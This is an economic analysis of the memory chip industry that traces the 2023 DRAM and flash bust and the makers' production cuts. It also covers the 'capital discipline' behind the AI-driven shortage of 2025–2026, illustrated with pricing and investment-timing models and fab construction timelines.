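Phone and PC makers had stocked up on chips during the pandemic. When inflation rose and shoppers bought fewer devices, these manufacturers used up their stocks instead of ordering more. Memory prices fell 20% in the third quarter of 2022. By April 2023 they had dropped about 70% in nine months, according to Reuters' *Samsung to cut chip output to ride out downturn; shares rally* (2023).

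Micron was among the first to react. In September 2022 it cut its planned investment for the next fiscal year by more than 30% and its spending on chipmaking equipment by nearly half. It then started about 20% fewer DRAM and flash wafers, according to a company release on the hardware site TechPowerUp. By June 2023 the reduction was close to 30%, according to Micron's *Further reducing wafer starts to approach 30% in both DRAM and NAND* (2023).

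SK Hynix (2022) called the deterioration in the market "unprecedented" and announced on October 26 that it would cut 2023 investment by more than half and make fewer of its less profitable products. An executive compared the size of the investment cut with those of 2008 and 2009, according to Daum's *SK hynix to halve capex ‘23 with Q3 income off over 60%*. Western Digital (2023), which still owned Sandisk's flash business, put 30% fewer flash wafers into production starting in January.

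Samsung held out until April 7, 2023, when it reported a 96% fall in quarterly profit and announced a "meaningful" cut in memory production. It did not give the size of the cut. Neither Samsung officials nor analysts could recall the company announcing such a cut before. Samsung's shares rose 4.5% in early trading and SK Hynix's rose 5.6%, because investors expected the cut to support prices.

SK Hynix lost 3.4 trillion won in the first quarter of 2023 on revenue of only 5.1 trillion won, according to its release on TechPowerUp. The figures below come from company reports, except Samsung's loss, which comes from a CNBC report carried by NECN. They cover different years, and those for Samsung and Western Digital include products other than memory.

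| Company | Year | Operating loss | Cut in production | Capex | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, chip division | 2023 | 14.9 trillion won (about $11 billion) | "Meaningful", size undisclosed | 48.4 trillion won | NECN; Samsung (2024) |
| SK Hynix | 2023 | 7.7 trillion won (about $6 billion) | Less profitable products | Planned cut of more than 50% | SK Hynix (2024); SK Hynix |
| Micron | Sept. 2022–Aug. 2023 | $5.7 billion | Nearly 30% of DRAM and flash wafers | $7.0 billion, down 41% | Micron's *Increasing demand and disciplined supply improving industry outlook* (2023); Micron |
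| Western Digital, including Sandisk | July 2022–June 2023 | $1.3 billion | 30% of flash wafers | $0.8 billion, down 27% | Western Digital (2023); Western Digital |

Kioxia's loss in the year to March 2024 adds about $1.7 billion, on top of the ¥99 billion it had lost the year before.

Micron's revenue halved, from $30.8 billion to $15.5 billion, while its inventories rose from $6.7 billion to $8.4 billion. They rose even though Micron had written off $1.8 billion of their value because it expected to sell the chips for less than they had cost. At its latest quarter's rate of sales, it held almost six months' supply, valued at cost. By October 2025, DRAM suppliers were down to 2–4 weeks of supply. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Micron's inventories include raw materials and unfinished chips, but the drop was still very large.

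Western Digital sold both flash and hard drives. Its flash revenue fell by 38% and its hard-drive revenue by 31%. Flash gross margin fell from 36% to 7%, and was minus 12% in the final quarter, while hard-drive gross margin fell only from 29% to 24%. Hard-drive makers also faced excess stock at their cloud customers, and Western Digital took charges for idle plants in both businesses. But its hard drives still sold for well above what they cost to make, while flash prices had fallen so far that by the final quarter the company was selling flash at a loss.

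Western Digital ended its fiscal year with $3.7 billion in inventory, almost the same as at the start, after cutting it by nearly $300 million in the last three months. The company reduced its rate of capital spending by more than 50% in the second half of the year, according to MarketBeat's *Western Digital Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*.

Samsung, by contrast, cut production but not investment. Its capital spending in 2023 was 53.1 trillion won, the same as in 2022, and 48.4 trillion of that went to its chip division. The money for memory went mainly into infrastructure at its Pyeongtaek site and more capacity for HBM and other advanced DRAM. Samsung had often gained on its rivals by investing when they could not afford to, as Lee describes, and it had the cash to do so again.

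Prices recovered in the second half of 2023. SK Hynix made a small operating profit in the last quarter, after four straight quarterly losses. Samsung's DRAM business also returned to profit, although its chip division as a whole still lost 2.2 trillion won. Kioxia attributed the recovery in flash to makers' production cuts, and its average price in dollars rose by around 20% in the first quarter of 2024. Demand was also recovering, so the cuts were not the only cause, but the makers had good reason to conclude that producing less had worked.

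### How the losses led to capital discipline

Capital discipline is the policy of limiting new capacity to protect prices and returns, even when demand is strong. Micron's 2023 accounts help explain the policy's appeal. In that year, the worst on record, Micron made an operating loss of $5.7 billion, but its operations still brought in $1.6 billion of cash because so much of its costs was depreciation on existing plants. Net capex of $7.0 billion left the company about $5.5 billion short of cash, and its long-term debt nearly doubled to $13.1 billion.

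Cutting capital spending in a slump does little to help, because a company has already spent much of the money. Micron's capital spending was $12.0 billion in the fiscal year before the bust, or 39% of its revenue. In 2023 it spent 41% less, but that was 45% of revenue, because revenue fell even faster. To avoid this, a company has to limit its investment during the boom.

The executives who went through the bust were still in charge when the AI shortage began. Sanjay Mehrotra was Micron's chief executive in both periods, and Kim Woo-Hyun was already SK Hynix's chief financial officer in January 2024. David Goeckeler ran Western Digital during the losses and then became head of Sandisk. As the market recovered, Micron credited "disciplined supply" and SK Hynix promised to minimize any increase in its 2024 capital spending.

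Consolidation had also given makers more reason to hold back. In the worked example, one more unit of output lowers the price of every unit by 2. A maker that sells 5 of the 100 units gets 98 for its extra unit and loses 10 on the rest of its sales, so its revenue rises by 88. A maker that sells 36, close to Samsung's share of the DRAM market in late 2025, also gets 98 but loses 72, so its revenue rises by only 26. If each new unit costs 80, only the small maker has reason to build. Each maker can decide this without consulting its rivals. The calculation assumes that rivals keep their output fixed, which they did not do in 2007.

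Memory makers had also become slower at cutting costs. Patel and colleagues estimate that DRAM density roughly doubled over the past decade, compared with a hundredfold increase per decade when the industry was progressing fastest. Rivals with cheaper chips used to drive out makers that fell a year behind. Falling behind is now less dangerous, which weakens the main reason Lee gives for expanding at a loss.

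Patel and colleagues report that the makers were already holding back before the 2023 losses. They describe capital spending during the pandemic, after the painful downturn of 2018 and 2019, as cautious and selective, and focused mostly on denser chips rather than new factories. If that is right, restraint did not prevent the industry's worst losses. Building fewer factories can prevent a surplus caused by overbuilding, but it protects makers much less when customers stop buying and use up their stocks instead.

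The cuts of 2023 also helped to cause the next shortage. According to an analysis on SemiWiki, a chip industry site, memory makers' capex fell below what they needed to maintain existing capacity, and there were signs that capacity had been shrinking since the third quarter of 2022. In *DRAM Super-Cycle?*, Hutcheson (2025) called the shortage of late 2025 in some ways "a classic reversal" of the 2023 glut. AI made the shortage much worse by raising demand and shifting wafers to HBM, but the makers entered it with less capacity than they would have had without the bust.

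Willy Shih, a Harvard Business School professor who has followed chip cycles since the 1980s, gave an example in *Wall Street thinks memory is AI's golden ticket* (Roytburg, 2026). About three years earlier, when the industry was losing money, an executive at a memory maker told him that the company was waiting for the right point in the cycle to start a new factory. Shih thought the company should have started right then. But a company in Micron's position would have had to borrow even more to do it.

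### What earlier claims that the cycle had ended were worth

The failures of Qimonda and Elpida led some observers to expect DRAM's dramatic price swings to subside eventually. Lee, who reported this view among industry experts in 2015, hypothesized that severe busts remove weak companies, the survivors find it easier to match capacity to demand, and the cycle eventually vanishes. The hypothesis required that entry become harder and that no outside technology upset the market. The supporting evidence was that DRAM prices had been stable since 2013 and that the three remaining makers were restraining capacity.

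Two years of stable prices were weak evidence that a four-decade pattern of cycles had ended. A downturn came in 2018 and 2019, within four years of the paper's publication, and in 2023 the five companies lost more than twice the $10 billion that DRAM makers had lost in 2007 and 2008. These downturns show that having three dominant companies was not enough to end the cycle. The larger loss does not show that the 2023 bust was proportionally deeper, because the industry had grown and the 2023 figure includes flash.

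Lee was right about one important effect of consolidation. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron all survived the 2023 bust, whereas earlier busts had bankrupted DRAM makers or driven them out. But large companies can stop a race to overbuild and still suffer badly when demand falls. Concentration did not shorten construction times or stop customers from hoarding chips. New companies could also still enter the market, as China's CXMT did when it began selling DRAM after the paper appeared.

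Similar claims returned with the AI boom. Micron told investors that AI had "structurally transformed" the memory industry, according to Kiplinger's *Investors Grapple with an Extraordinary Memory Chip Boom*. The Next Web's *The AI boom broke the memory market* goes further and argues that the old cycle has "snapped" because prices rose in 2025 and 2026, when they should have been drifting down. Yet the same article warns of a brutal bust if AI demand disappoints just as new factories open, which would repeat the old cycle.

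Patel and colleagues expect this boom to last longer than earlier ones, which by their account turned within one or two years. The swing in profits has been larger too. Kioxia made an operating profit of ¥870 billion in the year to March 2026, according to its *Earnings Release FY2025 4Q* (2026), two years after a ¥253 billion loss. Shih expects the "same cycle, except bigger amplitude". William Kerwin, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, also thinks the cycle continues, and told clients that the key question was when it would peak and how far it would then fall. Kerwin added that memory makers still do not want to overbuild.

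## Why would a producer prefer a shortage to the risk of a surplus?

A memory maker that adds capacity sells more chips, but it helps push down the price of every chip it sells. If buyers badly need the chips, the lower price can cost makers more than the extra sales bring in. A factory also costs billions of dollars and has little other use, so a company that doubts demand will last may do better to wait. But a company may gain by expanding while its rivals hold back, and in a long boom it can lose more money by waiting than it saves.

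### How producing more can bring in less

Suppose four equal makers each take in $100 billion a year, and every 1% rise in the industry's output cuts the price by 2.5%. If all four produce 10% more, the price falls by 25%. Each maker then sells 110% of its old volume at 75% of the old price, so its revenue falls by 17.5%, to $82.5 billion.

If one maker alone expands by 10%, the industry's output rises by only 2.5% and the price falls by 6.25%. That maker's revenue rises by about 3%, before the cost of the plant. Rivals that kept their output the same lose about 6% of their revenue.

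| Makers that expand by 10% | Revenue of each maker that expands | Revenue of each maker that does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $100 billion |
| One | $103.1 billion | $93.8 billion |
| Three | $89.4 billion | $81.3 billion |
| All four | $82.5 billion | – |

The four makers together take in $400 billion if none of them expands and $330 billion if they all do. Yet each maker takes in more by expanding, whatever the others do. By expanding, it gets $103.1 billion instead of $100 billion if the other three hold back, and $82.5 billion instead of $81.3 billion if they expand too. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each maker does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off.

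The cost of the plant can remove the incentive to expand alone. A maker that does so gains $3.1 billion in revenue from chips that would have sold for $10 billion at the old price, so it profits only if those chips cost less than about 31% of the old price to make, including their share of the factory. Flash makers had a gross margin of about 20% in August 2025, according to *Memory/Storage*, an interview transcript from the research firm Bernstein (Newman, Li and Sun, 2026). Their costs were therefore about 80% of the price, and on these assumptions expanding would have lost money.

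Counterpoint Research's *SanDisk Investor Day Caching Out the NAND Cycle with Contracts* reports that by 2026 Sandisk had a gross margin target of 80%. At that margin, costs are about 20% of the price, so a maker that expanded alone would gain. The comparison is rough, because chips from a new factory may cost more than those from an old one. Still, the high prices that make holding back profitable for the group also make expanding more tempting for each member.

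Small makers have the most to gain from adding capacity, because a lower price costs them less on their existing sales. The example also leaves out the chance to take business from weaker rivals, which led Samsung to keep investing during past slumps.

The DRAM price-fixing cartel of 1999 to 2002 shows how hard restraint can be to maintain. *Collusion Along the Learning Curve* (Asmat, 2016) compared the output of 11 members with that of companies outside the cartel. Asmat, a US Justice Department economist writing in a personal capacity, estimated that members cut output more on the oldest of three chip generations than on the newer two. The price of the oldest chips rose by as much as 25%, while prices of the newer ones fell. On the newest generation, Asmat found signs that some members had broken the agreement. A maker learns to produce a new chip more cheaply by making more of it, so holding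 back on new chips also raises its future costs. The cartel's members had met and exchanged emails to agree on prices and supply. Companies with no agreement would presumably find it even harder to hold back on their newest products, which AI customers most wanted in 2026.

For much of 2026, price mattered far more to profits than volume did. Sandisk's average prices rose about 140% in a single quarter, according to Quartr's *Sandisk (SNDK) Bernstein 42nd Annual Strategic Decisions Conference summary*, while the company kept its target of mid-to-high-teens growth in bits. A full year of that growth would add far less revenue than the one-quarter price rise did. Surging demand caused much of the price rise, so it does not measure what Sandisk gained by holding back, but it does show how little a company had to lose by growing slowly.

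Much of the money came from other technology companies. Tyagi (2026) of S&P Global describes the shortage as moving earnings from memory makers' customers to the makers. Even Qualcomm, which sells phone processors, faced a difficult year, partly because phone makers could not get enough components.

### Why waiting can be worth more than building

Another hypothetical plant costs $15 billion and will return $25 billion if the boom lasts or $5 billion if it fades. A company that builds it now will either gain or lose $10 billion, so it breaks even on average if both outcomes are equally likely.

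The company could instead wait a year to see whether the boom lasts. If the boom fades, the company does not build and loses nothing. If the boom lasts, the company builds late and misses a year of high prices, so the plant returns only $20 billion, for a profit of $5 billion.

| Chance that the boom fades | Average profit from building now | Average profit from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $6 billion | $4 billion |
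| 33.3% | $3.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| 40% | $2 billion | $3 billion |
| 50% | $0 | $2.5 billion |
| 60% | –$2 billion | $2 billion |

Waiting costs the company $5 billion if the boom lasts and saves it $10 billion if the boom fades, so waiting is the better choice when the chance of a fade exceeds one in three. At 40%, the plant is still a good investment on average, but the company would do better to wait before building it.

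Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) explains the theory behind this result in detail. A company that can delay an investment it would be unable to recover has something like a stock option, which gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy a share at a set price. Building a plant uses up the option, so the company should count the option's lost value as part of the plant's cost.

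Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of an $800 factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, building immediately is worth $300, but waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. The company should build immediately only if the factory costs less than $642, or if the chance of a price rise is at least 88%. Even a company that cares only about its average profit should wait, so the result doesn't depend on managers being timid or remembering past losses.

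Uncertainty affects how large a plant a company builds, as well as when it builds. In an earlier paper, Pindyck found that if a company cannot undo its investment, even moderate uncertainty makes the best capacity much smaller.

Mason and Weeds (2003), in *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?*, find that the threat of being beaten to a market reduces the value of waiting, sometimes to zero. Suppose a rival's new plant would cut the late builder's return from $20 billion to $15 billion. Waiting would then be worth nothing, and the company should build now unless demand is more than 50% likely to fade. A memory maker is therefore more likely to wait if it expects its rivals to wait too.

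Long construction times also weaken the case for waiting. A company that waits a year learns what demand is like at the end of that year, but its factory may not open until years later. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* finds that uncertainty has much less effect on investment plans when construction takes a long time. Under plausible assumptions, uncertainty even leads companies to build slightly earlier, though with smaller plants. The one-in-three threshold is therefore too cautious for a new DRAM factory and fits better where a company can add equipment to an existing building within about a year.

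Customers can also make building now more attractive by sharing the risk. If a contract raised the plant's return from $5 billion to $10 billion in the event that demand fades, building now would be the better choice as long as the chance of a fade was below 50%.

### What shareholders rewarded

Micron's shares fell about 6% on March 19, 2026, after the company added $5 billion to its capital spending plan for the fiscal year. Micron had just reported record margins and forecast revenue of $33.5 billion for the next quarter, 38% more than analysts expected. Mike O'Rourke, a strategist at the brokerage JonesTrading, said that adding capacity reinforced the belief that the shortage was "a temporary phenomenon" and that memory would become a commodity again (Jose and Lamba, 2026, *Micron shares slip as hefty spending plans eclipse strong AI-fueled earnings*).

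One day's trading is limited evidence. Micron's shares had already risen more than 61% that year, so some investors may have been taking profits. Western Digital and Seagate also fell before the market opened, even though Micron does not make hard drives, so part of the drop probably reflected investors' changing view of the whole sector. But Micron had beaten expectations by a wide margin, and O'Rourke's explanation matches the output example: new capacity lowers the prices investors expect in later years.

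Investors also doubted that flash profits would last, judging by share prices. Newman and colleagues report that on May 4, 2026, Sandisk's shares traded at 6.3 times the earnings per share that Bernstein expected for 2027, compared with 21.9 times for Western Digital and 22.7 times for Seagate. A low ratio usually means that investors expect profits to fall. Bernstein recommended all three stocks but warned that Sandisk's near-term figures looked high and could drop with the flash cycle.

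At Western Digital's ratio, a Sandisk share would have cost about $4,390 instead of $1,256. The two companies differ in many ways, so Sandisk could not expect to close the whole gap. But if it persuaded investors that its profits would last, its share price could rise far more than it would from a 10% increase in output. That gives executives a reason to limit new capacity and to say publicly that they are doing so.

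But shareholders did not punish every company that expanded. Bloomberg's *‘This Time Is Different’* (2026) reported in January that Sandisk, Western Digital, Micron and Seagate had been the best-performing shares in the S&P 500 since the end of 2024. Micron's shares rose more than 240% in 2025, even as it sharply increased capital spending. Investors may tolerate heavy spending as long as they expect demand to grow faster than supply.

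The makers also had other uses for their cash. Seagate's chief financial officer, Gianluca Romano, told investors that its factories were full and that it planned to return more than 75% of its free cash flow to shareholders. It had also cut its debt from over $6 billion to under $4 billion, according to MarketBeat. Sandisk had reduced a term loan from $2 billion to $1.3 billion by late 2025, Quartr reports, and Western Digital was spending several times as much on buybacks as on equipment. A company can stop buying back shares as soon as sales weaken, and lower debt makes a slump easier to survive, while money spent on a half-used factory has neither advantage.

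### A former flash executive's explanation

Robert Soderbery ran Western Digital's flash business, now Sandisk, and left just over a year before Bernstein interviewed him for an audience of investors in May 2026. An audience member asked when flash makers would commit to meaningful capital spending. Soderbery replied that every one of them "bears the scars of the last few years" and that flash had been a terrible business for five to nine years. He said adding capacity was "not imperative" for them, just as buyers had felt no obligation to pay more when flash was cheap.

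Soderbery blamed some of this caution on how customers had bought flash. Under the old long-term agreements, a supplier reserved capacity at an agreed price. The customer could decline to take the chips, but would try to enforce the deal if it needed them and the supplier could not deliver. Soderbery placed the hyperscalers at the "more predatory end" of the buyers. These one-sided contracts made it very difficult for makers to plan investment.

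He also said that prices had to rise and stay high for a few quarters before makers trusted the demand. New equipment then took about a year to arrive and a couple of months to get working. By his account, even a maker that wanted to grow could take about two years from the first price rise to produce more.

Past underinvestment made the price rise steeper. AI companies wanted large, fast drives that only the latest generation of flash could supply, and that generation was perhaps 30–35% of the industry's capacity. The makers had been under too much financial pressure to upgrade the rest. AI companies would pay almost any price for the right drives, he said, because storage was a small part of their costs and a lack of it could idle hundreds of billions of dollars of other equipment.

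Soderbery gave another example of why makers would choose margin over volume. Moving the whole flash industry to its next generation costs about $50 billion and produces about 50% more bits. Flash makers might need two or three such moves, at a cost of perhaps $150 billion, to take much of the storage market from hard drives. They would then have to sell at a gross margin of about 30% to compete. Soderbery said that as an investor, he would rather own an AI storage company with a margin of 50% or 80% than a flash company with more volume and a 29% margin.

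Soderbery said of hard drives that "the first rule of oligopoly" is not to add capacity unless you are making the margins you want. The hard-drive makers had lived through ten years of oversupply and did not intend to go back. He expected them to deliver returns to investors for a long time without worrying too much about the capacity they gave customers.

Soderbery could speak more freely than a current executive, and he knew how flash makers had planned their spending. But he had left before the shortage, so his remarks are not a first-hand account of what Sandisk or the drive makers decided during it. His remarks about oligopoly describe how he thought such companies should and would act. IDC's *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about memory in June, saying that supply was not absent but "being managed". It cites the lessons makers had learned from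 earlier cycles, which is close to what Soderbery meant by "scars".

### The case for building more

Holding back output raises revenue only while buyers need almost the same amount of memory at any price, and over several years they can change how much they buy. Suppose a 1% rise in output eventually cuts the price by only 0.5%, instead of 2.5%. If every maker then produced 10% more, revenue would rise by 4.5%. Because a factory runs for many years, a maker that plans it around how buyers behave during a shortage may build too little.

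By 2026, buyers outside the data center were already adjusting. In *Demand Destruction*, techstock01 reports that forecasts for 2026 phone sales had gone from 2% growth to a 13% decline within six months, and forecasts for PCs from 8% growth to an 11% decline. Both declines were larger than in IDC's worst-case scenario at the start of the year. Memory's share of a phone's component cost had risen from about 15% to about 35%, and some device makers were cutting memory from 12 gigabytes to 8. A phone model that sold 13% fewer units and had 8 gigabytes instead of 12 would need 42% less memory in total.

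These lost sales did not hurt the makers immediately, because data centers bought the chips instead. The danger is that phone and PC makers will still need less memory when the new factories open, especially if AI spending has slowed by then. Some of the ways buyers reduced their use of memory and storage are also likely to outlast the shortage. *Single 32-bit Sub-Channel DDR5 DIMMs* (2026) analyzes a PC memory module with half the usual data width. Such modules have been technically possible since 2020, but they became a cheaper mass-market product only in 2025 and 2026, as AI demand tightened supply. Soderbery expected hyperscalers to store data more efficiently as well, for example by removing duplicates and moving little-used files from flash to hard drives.

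Data center buyers may also become more sensitive to price. TechInsights' *Why the AI Memory Shortage Could Keep DRAM and NAND Prices High* says availability now concerns them more than price. But Deloitte (2026) cites projections that memory will take about 30% of hyperscalers' data center investment in 2026 and 36% in 2027. At those levels, Soderbery's point that storage is a small cost for AI companies does not hold for memory as a whole. A company with a fixed budget would have to buy fewer servers if memory prices rose.

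Critics made a similar argument in the previous boom. IC Insights' *Are the Major DRAM Suppliers Stunting DRAM Demand?* (2018) found that DRAM shipments had grown more slowly as prices rose, with a correlation of –0.88 over 13 months. It also reported rumors that phone makers would fit 4 gigabytes of DRAM instead of 5. The correlation is weak evidence that high prices were reducing demand, because slower growth in supply would also have raised prices. IC Insights warned that if Chinese start-ups could make competitive DRAM, customers might flock to them and the "payback" for the established makers would be severe.

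That payback had still not come seven years later, when CXMT had only 5% of the market. But the shortage gave Chinese makers a better opening. Wccftech's *Memory Makers Rush to Build New Facilities* mentions two brands, Gloway and KingBank, that had switched from the big three to Chinese-made chips for 48-gigabyte memory kits. IDC expected CXMT and the Chinese flash maker YMTC to reach significant production milestones in 2026, though technology restrictions would limit how advanced their chips could be. An analyst quoted by Webull, a trading platform, thought Chinese capacity alone was unlikely to end the price boom soon and called a downturn in AI spending the "ultimate risk".

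The hyperscalers could also pay for a new competitor. In *Should the Hyperscalers control their own memory manufacturer?*, alexintel estimates that a very large one would need $100–150 billion of equipment. alexintel also suggests that the threat alone might persuade existing makers to offer dedicated factories at margins of around 50%, instead of the 60–70% that hyperscalers might otherwise face for years. A newcomer would also need engineers and a competitive process, and CXMT's slow rise shows how long that can take. But the sum is no longer impossible for customers that spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and the longer margins stay high, the more reason they have to try.

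Some analysts argued that the makers were investing too little. In April, Global Semi Research (2026) argued in *Memory Chipmakers Aren't Spending Too Much* that AI demand, a more disciplined industry and the economics of modern memory made this boom different. It was responding to investors who saw the new spending by Micron and SK Hynix as a repeat of past mistakes. Tom's Guide's *Someone asked me today how long the DRAM supply shortage would last* reported that the analyst Jukan Choi read data from SEMI, an industry association, as showing that DRAM production capacity would grow by only 4.8% a year through 2030, or about 26% over five years. Denser chips would make the number of bits grow faster than capacity, but spending on AI was growing much faster than both.

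Cooper (2026), in *‘DRAM Will Double or Triple From Here’ as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*, quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis as saying that DRAM "will double or triple from here". Patel reasoned that the industry needed that much capacity and would not get substantial new supply until 2028. The forecast implies that customers will not get enough memory, but it does not show that the makers chose badly, because companies with existing factories will profit enormously if prices double again. Holding back would have hurt the makers only if they could have earned still more by building, or if high prices drove away customers they would later need.

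Whether waiting makes sense depends heavily on how likely the boom is to fade. In the timing example, a company should wait if it puts the chance of a fade at 40%, but build if it puts the chance at 20%. The makers' public statements, such as Micron's claim that AI had transformed the industry, were closer to the 20% view. If they believed a fade was that unlikely, uncertainty gave them little reason to wait. They may have been less confident than they sounded, more concerned that new output would lower prices, or unable to build much faster.

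## Could the makers have built faster if they had wanted to?

The makers could have produced only slightly more in 2026. A memory factory takes at least two years to go from approval to useful output, even on a site the maker already owns. A new factory could have eased the 2026 shortage only if its owner had started it by about early 2024, when the makers were just recovering from their losses. Their decisions in 2025 and 2026 mattered mainly for supply in 2028 and later.

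### From approval to the first chips

A new memory factory costs $15–20 billion, according to CSIS. The building is the smaller part of that cost. SK Hynix planned to spend about 5.3 trillion won on the building for M15X, its newest DRAM factory in Cheongju, out of more than 20 trillion won for the whole project, according to its release on TechPowerUp.

The maker first needs land, permits and a power supply. Getting these can take years at a new site and almost no time at an existing one. SK Hynix's board approved M15X in April 2024, and the company planned to start construction by the end of that month.

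The next stage is the building's shell and the cleanroom inside it. M15X took about 18 months to reach this point. SK Hynix's first factory at Yongin, a new site, is much larger, with six cleanrooms in two shells. TechPowerUp's *SK hynix Board Approves Yongin Semiconductor Cluster Investment Plan* (2024) gives March 2025 as the start of construction, and SK Hynix expects to open the first cleanroom in February 2027, 23 months later. Construction will cost about 31 trillion won ($21.5 billion), excluding equipment.

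A maker can begin to install and test its chipmaking equipment only after the cleanroom is built, as the hardware site Notebookcheck points out. Equipping the factory then takes another 9 to 24 months, depending on what one counts, according to *Micron to begin work on 100 billion New York megafab imminently*.

The maker then has to raise output and reduce the share of faulty chips, while customers test the new factory's products before accepting them. Micron expects the first wafers from Idaho in mid-2027. But TrendForce's *Micron Reportedly Sees Memory Crunch Through 2028* (2026) reports that Christopher Moore, a Micron marketing vice president, expected customer approvals to delay substantial output until 2028. Samsung is trying to shorten this step by building half of its new P5 factory as an exact copy of the other half, so that customers don't have to repeat their tests. Borecraft's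 *Samsung expands DRAM production capacity*, a blog post relaying a Korean newspaper report, gives late 2028 as the target for mass production in the first half of P5.

Even with a finished building, it can take about 18 months to begin meaningful shipments. Micron bought an existing factory at Tongluo in Taiwan from Powerchip in March 2026. In its *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026), Micron expected meaningful shipments from there only in fiscal 2028, which begins around September 2027. It would need the time in between for equipment, ramp-up and customer approval.

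SK Hynix approved two more factories in August 2026, a flash factory in Cheongju called M17 and a second DRAM factory at Yongin, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix invests $38 billion in chip plants in South Korea* (2026). The company chose Cheongju for M17 because it could build fastest there, but the first cleanroom will still open 28 months after the board's decision.

| Factory | Decision | Construction start | First milestone | Source |
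|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix M15X | April 2024 | April 2024 | Completion planned for Nov. 2025, cleanroom opened early | TechPowerUp |
| SK Hynix Yongin 1 | July 2024 | March 2025 | Cleanroom, Feb. 2027 | TechPowerUp; SK Hynix |
| Micron Tongluo | Purchase completed March 2026 | Existing building | Meaningful shipments, from about Sept. 2027 | Micron |
| SK Hynix M17 | Aug. 2026 | Feb. 2027 | Cleanroom, Dec. 2028 | Evertiq |
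| SK Hynix Yongin 2 | Aug. 2026 | July 2027 | Cleanroom, June 2029 | Evertiq |

### Micron's New York site

Micron announced in October 2022 that it would build up to four factories in Clay, near Syracuse, at a cost of up to $100 billion over more than 20 years. It planned to start construction in 2024. But in September 2025, Micron said in its *MU Q4 2025 Earnings Call* that it had finished only the initial phases of its environmental study and was still working with state and federal authorities toward preparing the site.

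Micron had the permits by January 7, 2026, when it set the date for the groundbreaking ceremony (Micron, 2026), and it broke ground on January 16. *Micron to begin work* reports that construction of the first factory building was due to start in late 2026 and run until the second quarter of 2028. The factory could then start operating in early 2029 and produce a noticeable amount of DRAM by 2030. Micron's May 2026 slides on the project show mass excavation under way, about $20 billion of spending by the end of the decade and the first wafers in 2030 (Micron, 2026). Micron still gave 2030 as the date for the first wafers in the autumn, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026).

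*Micron to begin work* puts the delay at around five years, which looks too long. A five-year delay would mean that Micron had expected output in 2025, about three years after announcing a factory on an empty site. The delay is about two years when measured from the planned start of construction.

Much of the wait before 2026 at Micron's New York site was for permits, but the four years that follow are mostly construction, equipment and ramp-up. Even if Micron had doubled the budget on the day it broke ground, the site would have produced no chips in 2026 or 2027.

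Micron could move much faster in Idaho, where it already had a factory under construction. It began designing a second factory there in the summer of 2025 and expects wafers from it in late 2028, a little over three years later. Its New York site will take more than seven years from announcement to first wafers.

Micron plans to break ground on its third New York factory in 2033 and its fourth in 2039. No factory takes that long to build, so these dates mainly reflect how much memory Micron expects to sell. Companies can easily change such plans. In June 2026, SK Hynix moved the completion of its four Yongin factories from 2045 to 2033.

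### Why more HBM means fewer bits

HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM because of its design. The vertical connections through every chip in the stack and the wide link to the processor occupy space that could have held memory. Each stack also sits on a base chip that manages the data but adds no memory capacity.

Stacking wastes chips too, because a fault in one layer can ruin the rest. If each layer had a 99% chance of surviving assembly, about 89% of 12-layer stacks would work (0.99¹² ≈ 0.89), compared with about 85% of 16-layer stacks.

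In December 2025, Micron gave the three-to-one ratio for HBM against DDR5, the ordinary DRAM in current PCs and servers, and expected it to rise with each generation of HBM. By June its head of operations put it above three to one, according to S&P Global (2026).

Suppose a maker produces 100 units of ordinary DRAM and moves some of its wafers to HBM.

| Share of wafers moved to HBM | Ordinary DRAM | HBM at 3 to 1 | Total at 3 to 1 | Total at 4 to 1 |
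|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 90 | 3.3 | 93.3 | 92.5 |
| 20% | 80 | 6.7 | 86.7 | 85 |
| 30% | 70 | 10 | 80 | 77.5 |

Total output figures understate the loss to PC and phone makers, whose supply of ordinary DRAM falls by 10% when makers move 10% of their wafers away from it. If a year's progress in chip density adds 20% to the bits on every wafer, total output grows by only 12%. The supply of ordinary DRAM grows by 8%, less than half the growth PC and phone makers would have had without the shift.

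HBM yields fewer bits per wafer than ordinary DRAM because of physical limits, but the makers chose how many wafers to give it. Moving some wafers back to ordinary DRAM would have produced more bits, probably within months, because both products start on similar DRAM lines. It would also have left AI processors without the memory they need, and Micron had already committed all its 2026 HBM to customers.

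In the quarter that ended in February 2026, Micron's gross margin was 79% on memory for phones and PCs and 74% in its cloud memory unit, which sells HBM. Higher margins are therefore not an obvious reason for keeping so many wafers on HBM, although the comparison is rough because the cloud unit also sells other memory.

### What SK Hynix can add by 2028

SK Hynix planned to raise its DRAM capacity from about 550,000 wafers a month to roughly 1 million by 2030, according to a Korean report cited in TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly to Double DRAM Capacity to 1M Monthly Wafers* (2026). TrendForce added that the first Yongin factory would supply about 360,000 of the extra monthly wafers by the first half of 2030. According to CSIS, OpenAI alone reportedly signed agreements in 2025 for up to 900,000 wafers a month, twice SK Hynix's planned increase.

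Saleem (2026), in *SK hynix May Add Just One-Sixth Of Its Planned New Memory Capacity*, reported in July that the company might have only a sixth of its planned additions running by 2028. If the plan is the increase of 450,000 wafers a month, a sixth would be 75,000, which would raise SK Hynix's mid-2026 capacity by 14%.

The source of this estimate is not entirely clear. Saleem credits Bank of America at the start of the article and an unnamed Taiwanese industry insider later, while TechNews' *實際產能僅計畫 1/6？* (2026) credits the bank. Saleem also cites a forecast from the bank's analysis that South Korea's working memory capacity will grow by less than 10% a year, because makers will close older lines as they open new ones.

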